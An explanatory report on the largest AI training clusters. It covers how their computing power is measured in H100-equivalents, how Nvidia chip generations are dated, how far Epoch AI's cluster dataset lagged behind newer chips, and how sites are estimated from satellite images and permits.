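# The largest known AI training clusters: their computing power and the chip generations they use

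## Clusters, chip generations and how computing power is counted

AI developers train their largest models on clusters, which are groups of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips on one campus, usually wired to work on a single calculation. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own. Clusters have grown fast, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as about 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

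Nvidia releases a new or upgraded chip about once a year, but its customers keep the old ones running, so the biggest clusters at any date may rely largely on older chips. This lag matters for forecasts of AI progress and for trade policy. In December 2025 the US government was deciding whether Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip from an older generation, to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the H200 would probably stay useful for training frontier models, the most capable of their day, throughout 2026. Claims like this depend on how one counts computing power and divides chips into generations.

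### What a cluster is

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it as it processes data. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations. They measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). At its full theoretical speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 would need some 1,600 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand H100s would need six days at that speed, but in practice they would need a few weeks, because chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives or other chips finish. Epoch AI notes that developers of state-of-the-art models typically need more computing power than earlier models used.

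Chips that share a training run must repeatedly combine their results before they can continue, so a slow network leaves them waiting. In Nvidia's GB200 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink at 1.8 terabytes per second each, counting both directions. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists a 400-gigabit-per-second connection per GPU for traffic that leaves the rack, which is about 18 times slower in each direction.

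Epoch AI defines a GPU cluster as a large quantity of AI chips on one continuous campus, without significant physical separation. Despite the name, the definition also includes Google's and Amazon's chips, which are not GPUs. An AI data center, or site, consists of one or more nearby buildings that house AI chips and have a common hardware owner or operator. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings may or may not share a network, so a site can hold one cluster, several, or part of one. A ranking of sites will therefore not exactly match a ranking of clusters.

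A company's fleet is all the chips it can use, owned or rented, at every site. Fleets are hard to observe from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI points out that the arrangement for a given site is often secret, so researchers may know a building's capacity without knowing who uses it. A training run is one job, which may fill a cluster for weeks or use a fraction of it while the other chips run experiments and handle customers' requests. The size of a developer's largest cluster is therefore a better guide to what the developer could train there than to how many chips it used for any particular model.

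### Peak speed and number formats

Published chip speeds are theoretical peaks, which assume that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, which is 16 in the FP16 format, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster but usually makes its calculations less accurate. Nvidia introduced FP8 with its Hopper chips and FP4 with the Blackwell chips that followed.

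Epoch AI and IFP both prefer to compare chips using FP8. Epoch AI does so because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. IFP calls FP8 the leading format for training, but it also reports that 8-bit training was still in early adoption in 2025 and that most models used 16-bit formats. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. FP8 is therefore a reasonable convention, although not every developer trains in it.

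### Chip generations

A chip generation is a family of chips that share an architecture. The speeds below are per GPU, in petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s), and exclude the "sparse" doubling explained later.

| Generation | Main products | Announced | First volume shipments | Peak FP8 speed (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | May 2020 | May 2020 | No FP8 |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | March 2022 | From October 2022 | 1.979 |
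| Blackwell | B200, GB200, B300, GB300 | March 2024 | From December 2024 | 4.5 (B200, B300) or 5.0 (GB200, GB300) |
| Rubin | Rubin GPU, sold in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 2025; formal launch January 2026 | Autumn 2026 | 17.5 |

Of the A100, H100 and Blackwell, only the A100 reached customers on the day it was announced. Nvidia (2020) said on 14 May that it was already in full production and shipping. Nvidia unveiled Hopper on 22 March 2022, as covered in *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* (Smith, 2022). Six months later, Smith reported that the H100 would miss its planned third-quarter date and that the first systems would ship in October. AMAX (2024), a hardware vendor, had described Blackwell's specifications by 18 March. TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* dates Blackwell's release to early December and reports $11 billion in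 revenue from it by 26 January 2025.

Rubin had the longest gap between announcement and shipment. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, showed it at the company's 2025 conference, according to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia formally launched it at the CES trade show in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, and scheduled production shipments for the autumn. Measuring the age of a cluster's chips from announcement instead of shipment adds at least half a year for every generation since Ampere. Specifications can also change before shipment. Nvidia listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second at the CES launch and now lists it as 19.2.

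Blackwell Ultra, which Nvidia sells as the B300 and GB300, is an upgrade within the Blackwell generation. Nvidia lists it under the Blackwell architecture, and a GB300 rack has the same FP8 speed as a GB200 rack. The upgrade adds 50% more memory and raises FP4 speed without sparsity by 50%. The H200 is a similar upgrade to the H100, with more and faster memory but the same processing speed, so counting Blackwell Ultra as a new generation would mean counting the H200 as one too.

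IFP writes that Nvidia has moved from a cycle of two to three years to roughly one new generation per year, which holds if upgrades count as generations. If only new architectures count, the pace has quickened far less. The gaps between first shipments were about 29 months from Ampere to Hopper, 26 from Hopper to Blackwell and 22 from Blackwell to Rubin. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) describes plans that fit the same pattern, with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new architecture, Feynman, in 2028.

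Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips follow their own release schedules. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes a mix of TPU v6e and TPU v7. Amazon's sites use Trainium chips such as the Trainium2. None of these chips has a fixed counterpart among Nvidia's generations, so "newest" and "previous" are meaningful only when comparing chips from the same maker.

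### H100-equivalents

Large clusters often mix chips of different speeds, and a plain chip count then means little. Researchers convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their speed and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the speed of one H100. For a cluster of 110,000 GB200 chips at about 5.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each:

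110,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ = 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

5.5 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 278,000 H100e

Each GB200 thus counts as about 2.5 H100s. According to IFP, xAI's Colossus fleet had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s in June 2025. The 200,000 Hopper chips count as one H100e each and the GB200s add about 76,000, for roughly 276,000 H100e in total. Hopper chips made up 87% of the fleet by number but about 72% by computing power. Newer chips widen the gap between the two ways of counting. Nvidia is helping to build a Japanese installation with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, equivalent to about 243,000 H100e, which is not far below the computing power of the 110,000 GB200s.

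The H100e unit measures only arithmetic speed, not memory bandwidth or price. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e, although its memory bandwidth is 40% higher than an H100's. The extra bandwidth matters when a trained model answers requests, because memory is then usually the bottleneck. Chips of the same generation can also differ in speed. The H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules, counts as only 0.15 H100e.

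The result also depends on the number format.

| GPU | FP16 (petaFLOP/s) | FP8 (petaFLOP/s) | FP4 (petaFLOP/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | None | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 | 8.8 |

Hopper and Blackwell chips both run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the ratio between their speeds is the same at either precision. Rubin's FP8 speed is more than four times its FP16 speed, which means a Rubin GPU that counts as 8.8 H100s does the work of only about four in a 16-bit training run. A Rubin cluster rated at a million H100e would match fewer than half a million H100s on such a run. As Rubin chips spread, totals in H100e will overstate the growth in computing power for any developer that still trains in 16 bits.

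### Sparse speeds and the two meanings of "GB200"

Data sheets are a common source of error. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists an FP8 speed of 3,958 teraFLOP/s, with a footnote that the speed is half as high without sparsity. Sparsity is a hardware feature for models in which half the values, in a regular pattern, are zero. The chip skips the zeros and finishes twice as fast. Epoch AI believes that frontier training runs do not use sparsity, so it halves such figures. The result for the H100, 1,979 teraFLOP/s, is easy to confuse with the chip's FP16 speed with sparsity, which the data sheet lists as the same number.

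Using sparse speeds for both chips gives the same H100e count as using ordinary speeds, because the doubling cancels out. But dividing the GB200's sparse speed by the H100's ordinary one gives 556,000 H100e for the cluster of 110,000 chips, which is twice the right number.

Halving every published speed to remove the effect of sparsity can also give the wrong result. Nvidia's table for Rubin lists the FP8 speed without sparsity but the FP4 inference speed with it. For the GB300 rack, the FP4 speed is 1,440 petaFLOP/s with sparsity and 1,080 without, a ratio of four to three. Even careful specialists make mistakes with these figures. Lockwood's B300 table lists a higher FP4 speed without sparsity than with it, and the text below the table shows that the two numbers were swapped.

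The name "GB200" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it refers to an Nvidia "superchip" that combines one ordinary processor with two Blackwell GPUs. A full GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips and 72 GPUs. Companies and journalists often use "GB200" for a single GPU, and Epoch AI has found that "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", for example, usually means 50,000 GPUs. If it meant 50,000 racks, the total would be 3.6 million GPUs. If the 110,000 GB200s in the example were two-GPU superchips, the cluster would again have 556,000 H100e. Using the superchip's listed speed of 20 petaFLOP/s, which is both sparse and for two GPUs, would give 1.1 million H100e, four times the correct figure.

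A site's power capacity can be used to check how many GPUs it could hold. IFP lists a maximum of 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200 GPUs, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes about 2 kilowatts per GPU. A cluster of 110,000 GPUs should therefore need around 220 megawatts before cooling. 110,000 pairs of GPUs would need about 440 megawatts, so a site with much less could not hold them.

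### "Previous generation" as a moving label

The previous generation at a given date is the one before the newest generation shipping in volume. Hopper became the previous generation around the start of 2025, when Blackwell sales reached billions of dollars, and remained so through most of 2026. IFP used the term for Hopper in December 2025. Blackwell became the previous generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, when Nvidia's Rubin sales came to $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

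"Mostly previous-generation chips" described Hopper clusters in December 2025 and describes Blackwell clusters in December 2026, although a GB200 is two and a half times as fast as an H100. A cluster of GB200s that opened in the summer of 2026 had the newest generation of chips, but by November those same chips were previous-generation. The share of large clusters on previous-generation hardware can therefore jump within a single quarter without anyone installing or removing a chip.

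## Lists of named clusters and the count of December 2025

Lists of named clusters are the simplest evidence of which chips the largest installations use, because each entry gives a cluster's location, owner, chip type and number of chips. For years the best-known list was the Top500, a supercomputer ranking that dates from 1993. It depends on voluntary submissions, and cloud companies have little reason to take a cluster out of service to run a benchmark. It also ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI training needs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle cluster, which has 14,400 H100s, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Eagle scores about a quarter higher than Fugaku on the Top500's test but is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

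Pilz and his co-authors therefore compiled their own list of more than 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025 and called them "AI supercomputers". Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, later renamed it "GPU clusters" because some of the machines do work unrelated to AI.

### Building the dataset

Most candidates came from automated searches. A program ran the same Google queries for each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, using phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster". It passed the text of each page to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with instructions to list every cluster on the page and any chip counts. After duplicates were removed, more than 20,000 web pages yielded about 2,500 possible clusters. The researchers checked these by hand, looked up each cluster's chips, owner, location and starting date, and kept those that fit their definition. Epoch AI's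 staff rechecked over 500 key entries, concentrating on very large systems, Chinese systems and outliers.

Pilz and colleagues also drew on existing lists, including the Top500, results from the MLPerf benchmark, a GPU rental site and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models. The Top500 lists processor cores instead of chips, so they divided by the number of cores per chip. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for clusters in China and Hong Kong.

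To qualify, a cluster needed at least 1% of the theoretical performance of the largest cluster known when the qualifying cluster began operating. For clusters that opened after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100e, which was 1% of the largest cluster at the end of 2024. The definition does not require a network fast enough for large training runs, because owners rarely describe their networks. Pilz and colleagues accept this because an owner can replace a weak network for roughly 10 to 20% of the cluster's cost.

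The full dataset had 825 entries in March 2025. Of these, 99 failed the definition, 92 were possible duplicates, 36 might span several campuses, 15 were doubtful and 113 were still only plans. Excluding them left 470. The growth rates are based on only 57 of those, the clusters that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up between January 2019 and March 2025.

Many figures in the dataset are estimates. Owners reported power needs for only about 15% of the clusters. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues multiplied each chip's maximum power draw by the number of chips, then by 2.03 to cover other computing equipment, and then by a factor for cooling and power conversion, which was 1.10 in 2025. The largest cluster at the time was Colossus in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI now calls it Colossus 1 to distinguish it from the newer Colossus 2. With 200,000 chips at 700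 watts each, the formula gives a little over 310 megawatts. Epoch AI later cut the 2.03 multiplier to 1.82, which lowers the estimate to 280 megawatts.

The cost estimates are less certain. The researchers started from public chip prices, added fixed percentages for servers and networking, and subtracted a 15% bulk discount. They expect 90% of true costs to fall within a factor of about three of their estimates. For Colossus, which they put at $7 billion, the range is about $2 billion to $22 billion. These errors affect the growth rate less, provided they are similar from year to year.

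### Growth from 2019 to 2025

The 16-bit performance of leading clusters grew 2.5 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling about every nine months. The number of chips per cluster and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing 1.6 times a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year and power 2.0 times. Power grew more slowly than performance because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

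The performance of company-owned clusters grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for those of governments and universities. Company clusters also relied more on adding chips, with chip numbers growing 1.8 times a year and speed per chip 1.5 times. By March 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

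Speed per chip rose faster in leading clusters than among AI chips in general, which improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year at 16 bits. Pilz and colleagues think this is because the largest clusters mostly use the leading chips of their day. New generations still took time to spread. Nvidia's V100, the main chip of the Volta generation, made up more than 90% of the dataset's computing power between 2019 and 2021. The A100, from the Ampere generation that followed, first shipped in May 2020 but became the most common chip only by 2023. The H100 made up more than half of the total by July 2024, about 21 months after it first shipped.

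The projection below starts from Colossus and assumes each trend continues. The H100e column uses 16-bit speeds, so its values for machines older than Hopper cannot be compared with 8-bit totals.

| Date | Largest known cluster | AI chips | H100e (16-bit) | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 28,000 | 3,500 | 13 MW | $200 million |
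| June 2021 | OceanLight (China) | 108,000 | 6,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 38,000 | 14,600 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 25,000 | 24,600 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | xAI Colossus | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | Projection | 300,000 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2028 | Projection | 800,000 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion |
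| June 2030 | Projection | 2 million | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The largest known cluster grew much less smoothly than the trend, about sevenfold in the five years to June 2024 and then eightfold in the next nine months. The choice of number format can also affect the ranking. Frontier was the fastest machine of June 2022 at 16 bits, but Epoch AI also ranks clusters by their highest speed at any of 32, 16 or 8 bits. By that measure, Frontier had 92% of the performance of the Microsoft cluster associated with OpenAI's GPT-4.

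Pilz and colleagues considered the chips and money needed for 2030 attainable. Two million chips would be 1% to 27% of that year's production on their assumptions, and companies were already announcing investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Power looked harder to secure, because nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They expected a power shortage to push developers to spread training runs over several sites, which would make the size of a single cluster a weaker guide to what a company can train. Their 2030 figures also imply chips ten times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, whereas a Rubin GPU is about four times as fast.

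The projection for 2026 was far too low. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 megawatts of IT power in mid-2026. That is almost three times the projected half million H100e. Using the faster growth rate of company-owned clusters would have raised the projection only to about 700,000 H100e.

Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required, assuming that chips reached 40% of their peak speed. A developer could therefore train a record-setting model on part of a cluster near the top of the list, or on one far down it.

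### Coverage and the end of the dataset

In March 2025 the dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI cluster performance. Pilz and colleagues estimated this range by comparing their totals with outside estimates of chip production, company holdings and Chinese computing power. They also looked for the clusters behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for about half, but none for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's three Claude models in that group.

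The dataset's coverage varies by company and chip type. It included about 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly held, roughly 20% of Microsoft's, under 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. By chip type, it covered about 12% of A100s and under 4% of Google's TPUs. The paper gives a range of 20 to 37% for the H100 and H200 together, but the 830,000 chips it lists are 18 to 33% of its own production estimates. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit when a buyer publicises a large installation. Google uses its TPUs mostly in its own buildings and has less to gain from describing them.

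The public version of the dataset hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit. Epoch AI did this to protect its sources, after reports that Chinese organisations had become less open once American think tanks wrote about them. Pilz and colleagues add that some Chinese pages cited in public reports later lost their contents or began to serve malware. Coverage of China was still 10 to 20%, about the same as worldwide, but the visible Chinese entries often lack a chip type. Across the whole table, Epoch AI gives a primary chip type for only 283 of 482 entries.

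Because of these gaps, Pilz and colleagues limited their main analysis of market shares to countries and to the split between public and private owners. They did not compare chip types or individual companies, because uneven coverage would distort those results more. They list totals by chip in an appendix but warn that these are probably not representative. In that list, the H100 and H200 supply 77% of the 16-bit performance of operating clusters. Blackwell had been shipping for about three months, and no Blackwell chip reaches 10,000 units.

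In September 2025 the dataset was still in use, and Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) wrote in *GPU Clusters* that they aimed to add major clusters within a month of each one being announced. Two months later Epoch AI launched a second database, which relies on satellite images and permits. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, describes it as building on the older list but providing much more detail. It began with 13 sites in the United States, which accounted for an estimated 15% of all AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The older dataset had reached a similar share with hundreds of clusters.

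Epoch AI last updated the older dataset on 13 March 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. By 24 April it had marked the dataset as deprecated in a notice on *GPU Clusters* and directed readers to the newer database, now called AI Data Centers. In September 2026 that database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing power.

### The count of 18 in 20

IFP published its count on 7 December 2025. Eighteen of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters primarily used Hopper chips, including all of the top seven.

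The figure appeared in a paper on export policy, in which IFP warned that selling China large numbers of H200s would erode the American lead in computing power. IFP argued in part that Hopper chips remained important for frontier AI despite their age. If the largest known clusters still ran on Hopper, Chinese companies with enough H200s could build clusters of similar power. Shortly after the paper came out, Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow H200 exports.

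A high count helped this argument, so the count deserves close scrutiny. IFP also disclosed contrary evidence. In the same passage, it estimated that installed Hoppers provided only a little over half as much computing power in total as installed Blackwells, and elsewhere it acknowledged that Blackwells powered the largest planned clusters. The count covers what companies had already built and is weak evidence of what they were buying in late 2025.

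The source was almost certainly Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset. It was the main public list of this kind, IFP used other Epoch AI data in the same paper, and the surviving table gives almost exactly the same result. *Power & grid demand*, a web page on electricity and data centers, showed the top of that table in June 2026.

| Rank | Cluster | Primary chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xAI Colossus, phase 3 | H100 | 275,796 |
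| 2 | xAI Colossus, phase 2 | H100 | 200,000 |
| 3 | xAI Colossus, phase 1 | H100 | 100,000 |
| 4 | Meta 100k | H100 | 100,000 |
| 5 | OpenAI/Microsoft Goodyear, Arizona | H100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | Oracle OCI Supercluster | H200 | 65,536 |
| 7 | Tesla Cortex, phase 1 | H100 | 50,000 |
| 8 | El Capitan, phase 2 | AMD MI300A | 44,143 |

All of the top seven entries list a Hopper chip, as in IFP's count. Seventeen of the top 20 do, one fewer than IFP found. The 17 include two European machines with the GH200, which combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU. A single change near the bottom of the table could explain the difference, because several clusters there have about 10,000 H100e each.

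The three exceptions are El Capitan and two Oracle clusters, one with AMD chips and the other with Nvidia A100s. No cluster in the table's top 25 has Blackwell as its primary chip, a full year after Nvidia began shipping Blackwell in volume.

The table also lists Colossus three times. Phase 2 includes the 100,000 chips of phase 1, and phase 3 includes both. Pilz and colleagues removed superseded entries when they calculated shares of total performance, but anyone who sorts the table by size will count all three. With Colossus counted once, the top seven entries become five clusters and El Capitan moves up to sixth place, so Hopper is no longer the primary chip in all of the top seven. Hopper would still dominate, as the primary chip in 16 of the top 20 clusters. One of the other four would be a Chinese cluster with no recorded chip type.

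A cluster counted as "publicly documented" if a news report, press release, research paper or existing list had described it and Epoch AI had found the description. The top 20 therefore ranked only known clusters, and computing power fell steeply down the list, from about 276,000 H100e in first place to 10,000 in twentieth. An unannounced cluster of 50,000 Blackwell GPUs on one campus, equivalent to about 114,000 H100e at the B200's speed, would have ranked near the top if anyone had documented it.

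### Colossus 1 and the meaning of "primarily"

"Primarily" most likely reflects a field in the dataset. Epoch AI records a primary chip type for each cluster and, where it knows of one, a secondary type. It does not specify whether "primary" means the most units or the most computing power. Only 16 of 482 entries have a secondary type. A cluster's label can therefore stay the same while its owner adds many newer chips.

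Colossus 1 shows how far the two measures can diverge. xAI started with 100,000 H100s in 2024, doubled the total to 200,000 Hopper chips by March 2025 and had added 30,000 GB200s by June. The phase 3 entry still lists the H100 as its chip. IFP calculated Hopper's share of the computing power by multiplying each group of chips by its FP8 speed:

Hopper: 200,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 3.96 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

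GB200: 30,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ = 1.50 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Hopper's share: 3.96 ÷ (3.96 + 1.50) = 72.5%

Counting the GB200s at their FP4 speed of 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip doubles their contribution to 3.00 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and reduces Hopper's share to about 57%.

| How the chips count | Hopper's share | GB200s needed to match the 200,000 Hoppers |
|---|---|---|
| By number | 87% | 200,000 |
| By computing power, both at FP8 | 72.5% | About 79,000 |
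| By computing power, Hopper at FP8 and GB200 at FP4 | 57% | About 40,000 |

Colossus 1 counts as a Hopper cluster on all three measures, but the margin in the last row is small. Another 10,000 GB200s would have made it a Blackwell cluster by that measure, even though Hopper chips would still have outnumbered Blackwell chips five to one. Classifying a mixed cluster by its number of chips favours the older generation, because each newer chip performs more computation.

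The FP8 comparison is more realistic for training in 2025, since developers were not yet getting FP4's extra speed in training, according to IFP's industry contacts. The FP4 comparison is more reasonable for running trained models, because some companies had begun to use 4-bit models for that. Even then, a Hopper chip can get part of the benefit by storing a model's numbers in 4 bits and calculating in 8. The 57% figure is best read as a lower bound that would apply if xAI could use FP4 for everything on its GB200s.

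### Why the list leans towards older hardware

Some of Hopper's dominance was real. The H100 took 21 months from its first shipments to pass half of the dataset's computing power, and IFP made its count only 12 months after Blackwell's first shipments. At the same pace, Blackwell would not have reached half until about September 2026. But several features of the dataset would have kept new chips from showing up in the count even if they had spread faster.

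Late disclosure can leave recent clusters out of the count. Owners may wait months to announce a cluster, and some never do, while older clusters have had years to appear in news reports, company blogs and papers. Epoch AI dates a cluster's start to the first day it can confirm operation, often a few months after the actual start. It also counts a cluster as operational only when at least 80% of its GPUs are available for training. A large Blackwell installation that was two-thirds complete in December 2025 might therefore not count, even if its working chips already outperformed a finished Hopper cluster.

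The automated searches had a similar effect. They ended in March 2025, and their terms included "V100 cluster", "A100 cluster" and "H100 cluster" but no Blackwell product. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that naming these chips may have slightly raised the coverage of clusters that use them. Blackwell clusters from later in the year could enter the dataset only if Epoch AI's staff noticed them during routine updates, and from November Epoch AI was also running its new database.

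Upgrades also appear in the table late. When an owner expands a cluster, the existing entry keeps its original chips and date. Epoch AI creates a new entry if performance rises by more than 20% or most of the chips change, but only after someone learns of the upgrade. Until then, the table shows a partly modernised cluster as an old one. The earlier phases remain in the table after the new entry is added, as with Colossus, so one cluster can take up several places in a ranking.

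The largest omissions come from companies that publish little about their clusters. Pilz and colleagues note that a large fraction of AI chips goes to the biggest cloud companies, which may advertise their largest systems but have no incentive to reveal how many others they own. These companies were also among the most likely to have large numbers of Blackwells in 2025, so omitting their clusters can make Hopper look more common relative to Blackwell than it was. But the missing clusters at Google and Amazon often contain the companies' own chips, and adding them would lower Hopper's share of the top 20 without showing that Blackwell had replaced it.

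A company that wants attention from customers or investors has most reason to announce its newest and largest system, as xAI did with Colossus. The list therefore probably covers record-setting projects better than ordinary ones. This makes the top few places more reliable than the lower ones, where a cluster of 10,000 chips could qualify.

The totals suggest that the list missed a lot of computing power. Without the two superseded Colossus phases, the top 20 clusters in the surviving table add up to about 881,000 H100e, roughly 8% of the Hopper and Blackwell computing power that IFP expected companies to have installed by the end of 2025. Blackwell chips made up almost two-thirds of that expected power, yet no Blackwell-led cluster appeared on the list. Epoch AI was already finding such clusters in its newer site-by-site work. 404 Media quoted Epoch AI's conclusion that 110,000 GB200s were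 operational at one site, which is about 278,000 H100e and enough to tie with Colossus 1 for first place.

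## How sites are measured from satellite images, permits and filings

Epoch AI's newer database starts from physical evidence. AI chips are indoors, but they turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers identify this equipment in satellite images, work out how much power it can support and then estimate how many chips that power could run. Permits and company statements fill some of the gaps. The method is much better at measuring a site's power than at identifying its chips.

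### Finding sites

Leads come from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media posts and the older list of clusters. For example, that list included OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and the researchers learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times.

When a report names only a city or county, the researchers search images of the whole area. In Madison County, Mississippi, they noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land and matched its buildings to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, such as the nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park.

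From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse or factory, so the researchers look for a combination of three features. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. Chinese substations are often in their own buildings, but the cables coming out are still visible.

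The database mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later. It includes planned sites only if construction has begun and completion looks likely. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a minimum size of roughly 100 megawatts of IT power when fully built, with a lower minimum outside the United States.

By late November 2026 the database had grown from its original 13 sites to 99. It covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power at launch, 26% on 31 March 2026 and 46% on 3 December. The 90% interval for the December figure is 30% to 79%.

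Epoch AI estimates its coverage by dividing the computing power at its sites by the estimated computing power of all AI chips sold. For March 2026, its sites had 5.2 million H100e out of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, or about 26%. This assumes that chips start work three months after they are sold. If the delay was longer, fewer than 20.2 million H100e were running and the true coverage was higher.

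Coverage of the largest sites is probably much better, because the researchers looked for those first. They doubt that many sites are larger than those they found, but think they have probably missed at least one past record-holder. Some of the rest of the world's computing power is at the many sites below 100 megawatts, which get less attention in the news and are harder to find.

### Reading images, permits and filings

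Once they have an exact location, the researchers buy high-resolution images or commission new ones from satellite operators such as Vantor and Airbus. Counting fans requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or finer. At Abilene, such images show rows of units with 24 fans each, which the researchers recognise as air-cooled chillers. They also use free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which are too coarse to show individual fans but appear often enough to date when land was cleared and roofs were completed. For some sites, video and thermal images from drones help them tell whether a building is running.

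Permits give details that satellite images don't show. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak. But some install much less, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest sites, where an estimate based on generator capacity could be far below the site's peak power. Applications for gas turbines can be even more useful, because they often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner.

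Permits record plans, which companies may delay, shrink or expand, and many local governments do not publish permits online. Satellite images show what a company has actually built but reveal little about later phases until work on them begins. The researchers therefore prefer to have both.

Companies also disclose some figures. Crusoe, which develops the Abilene campus, published the campus's power capacity and number of GPUs in a 2024 report. SpaceX described the chips at Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public.

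### From cooling equipment to power

To turn images into megawatts, the researchers use a statistical model that predicts a cooling unit's capacity from its type and visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. They fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

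Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computing hardware, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. Peak PUE is higher than the annual average, which was 1.09 for Google in 2025, because cooling takes more power on hot days.

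A permit for a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the model. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute remove about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the permitted flow implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

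All of these numbers describe capacity. Epoch AI expects idle time and maintenance to keep average consumption at about 60 to 80% of capacity.

### From power to chips

When a company discloses its chips, the researchers can calculate in the other direction, from chips to power:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

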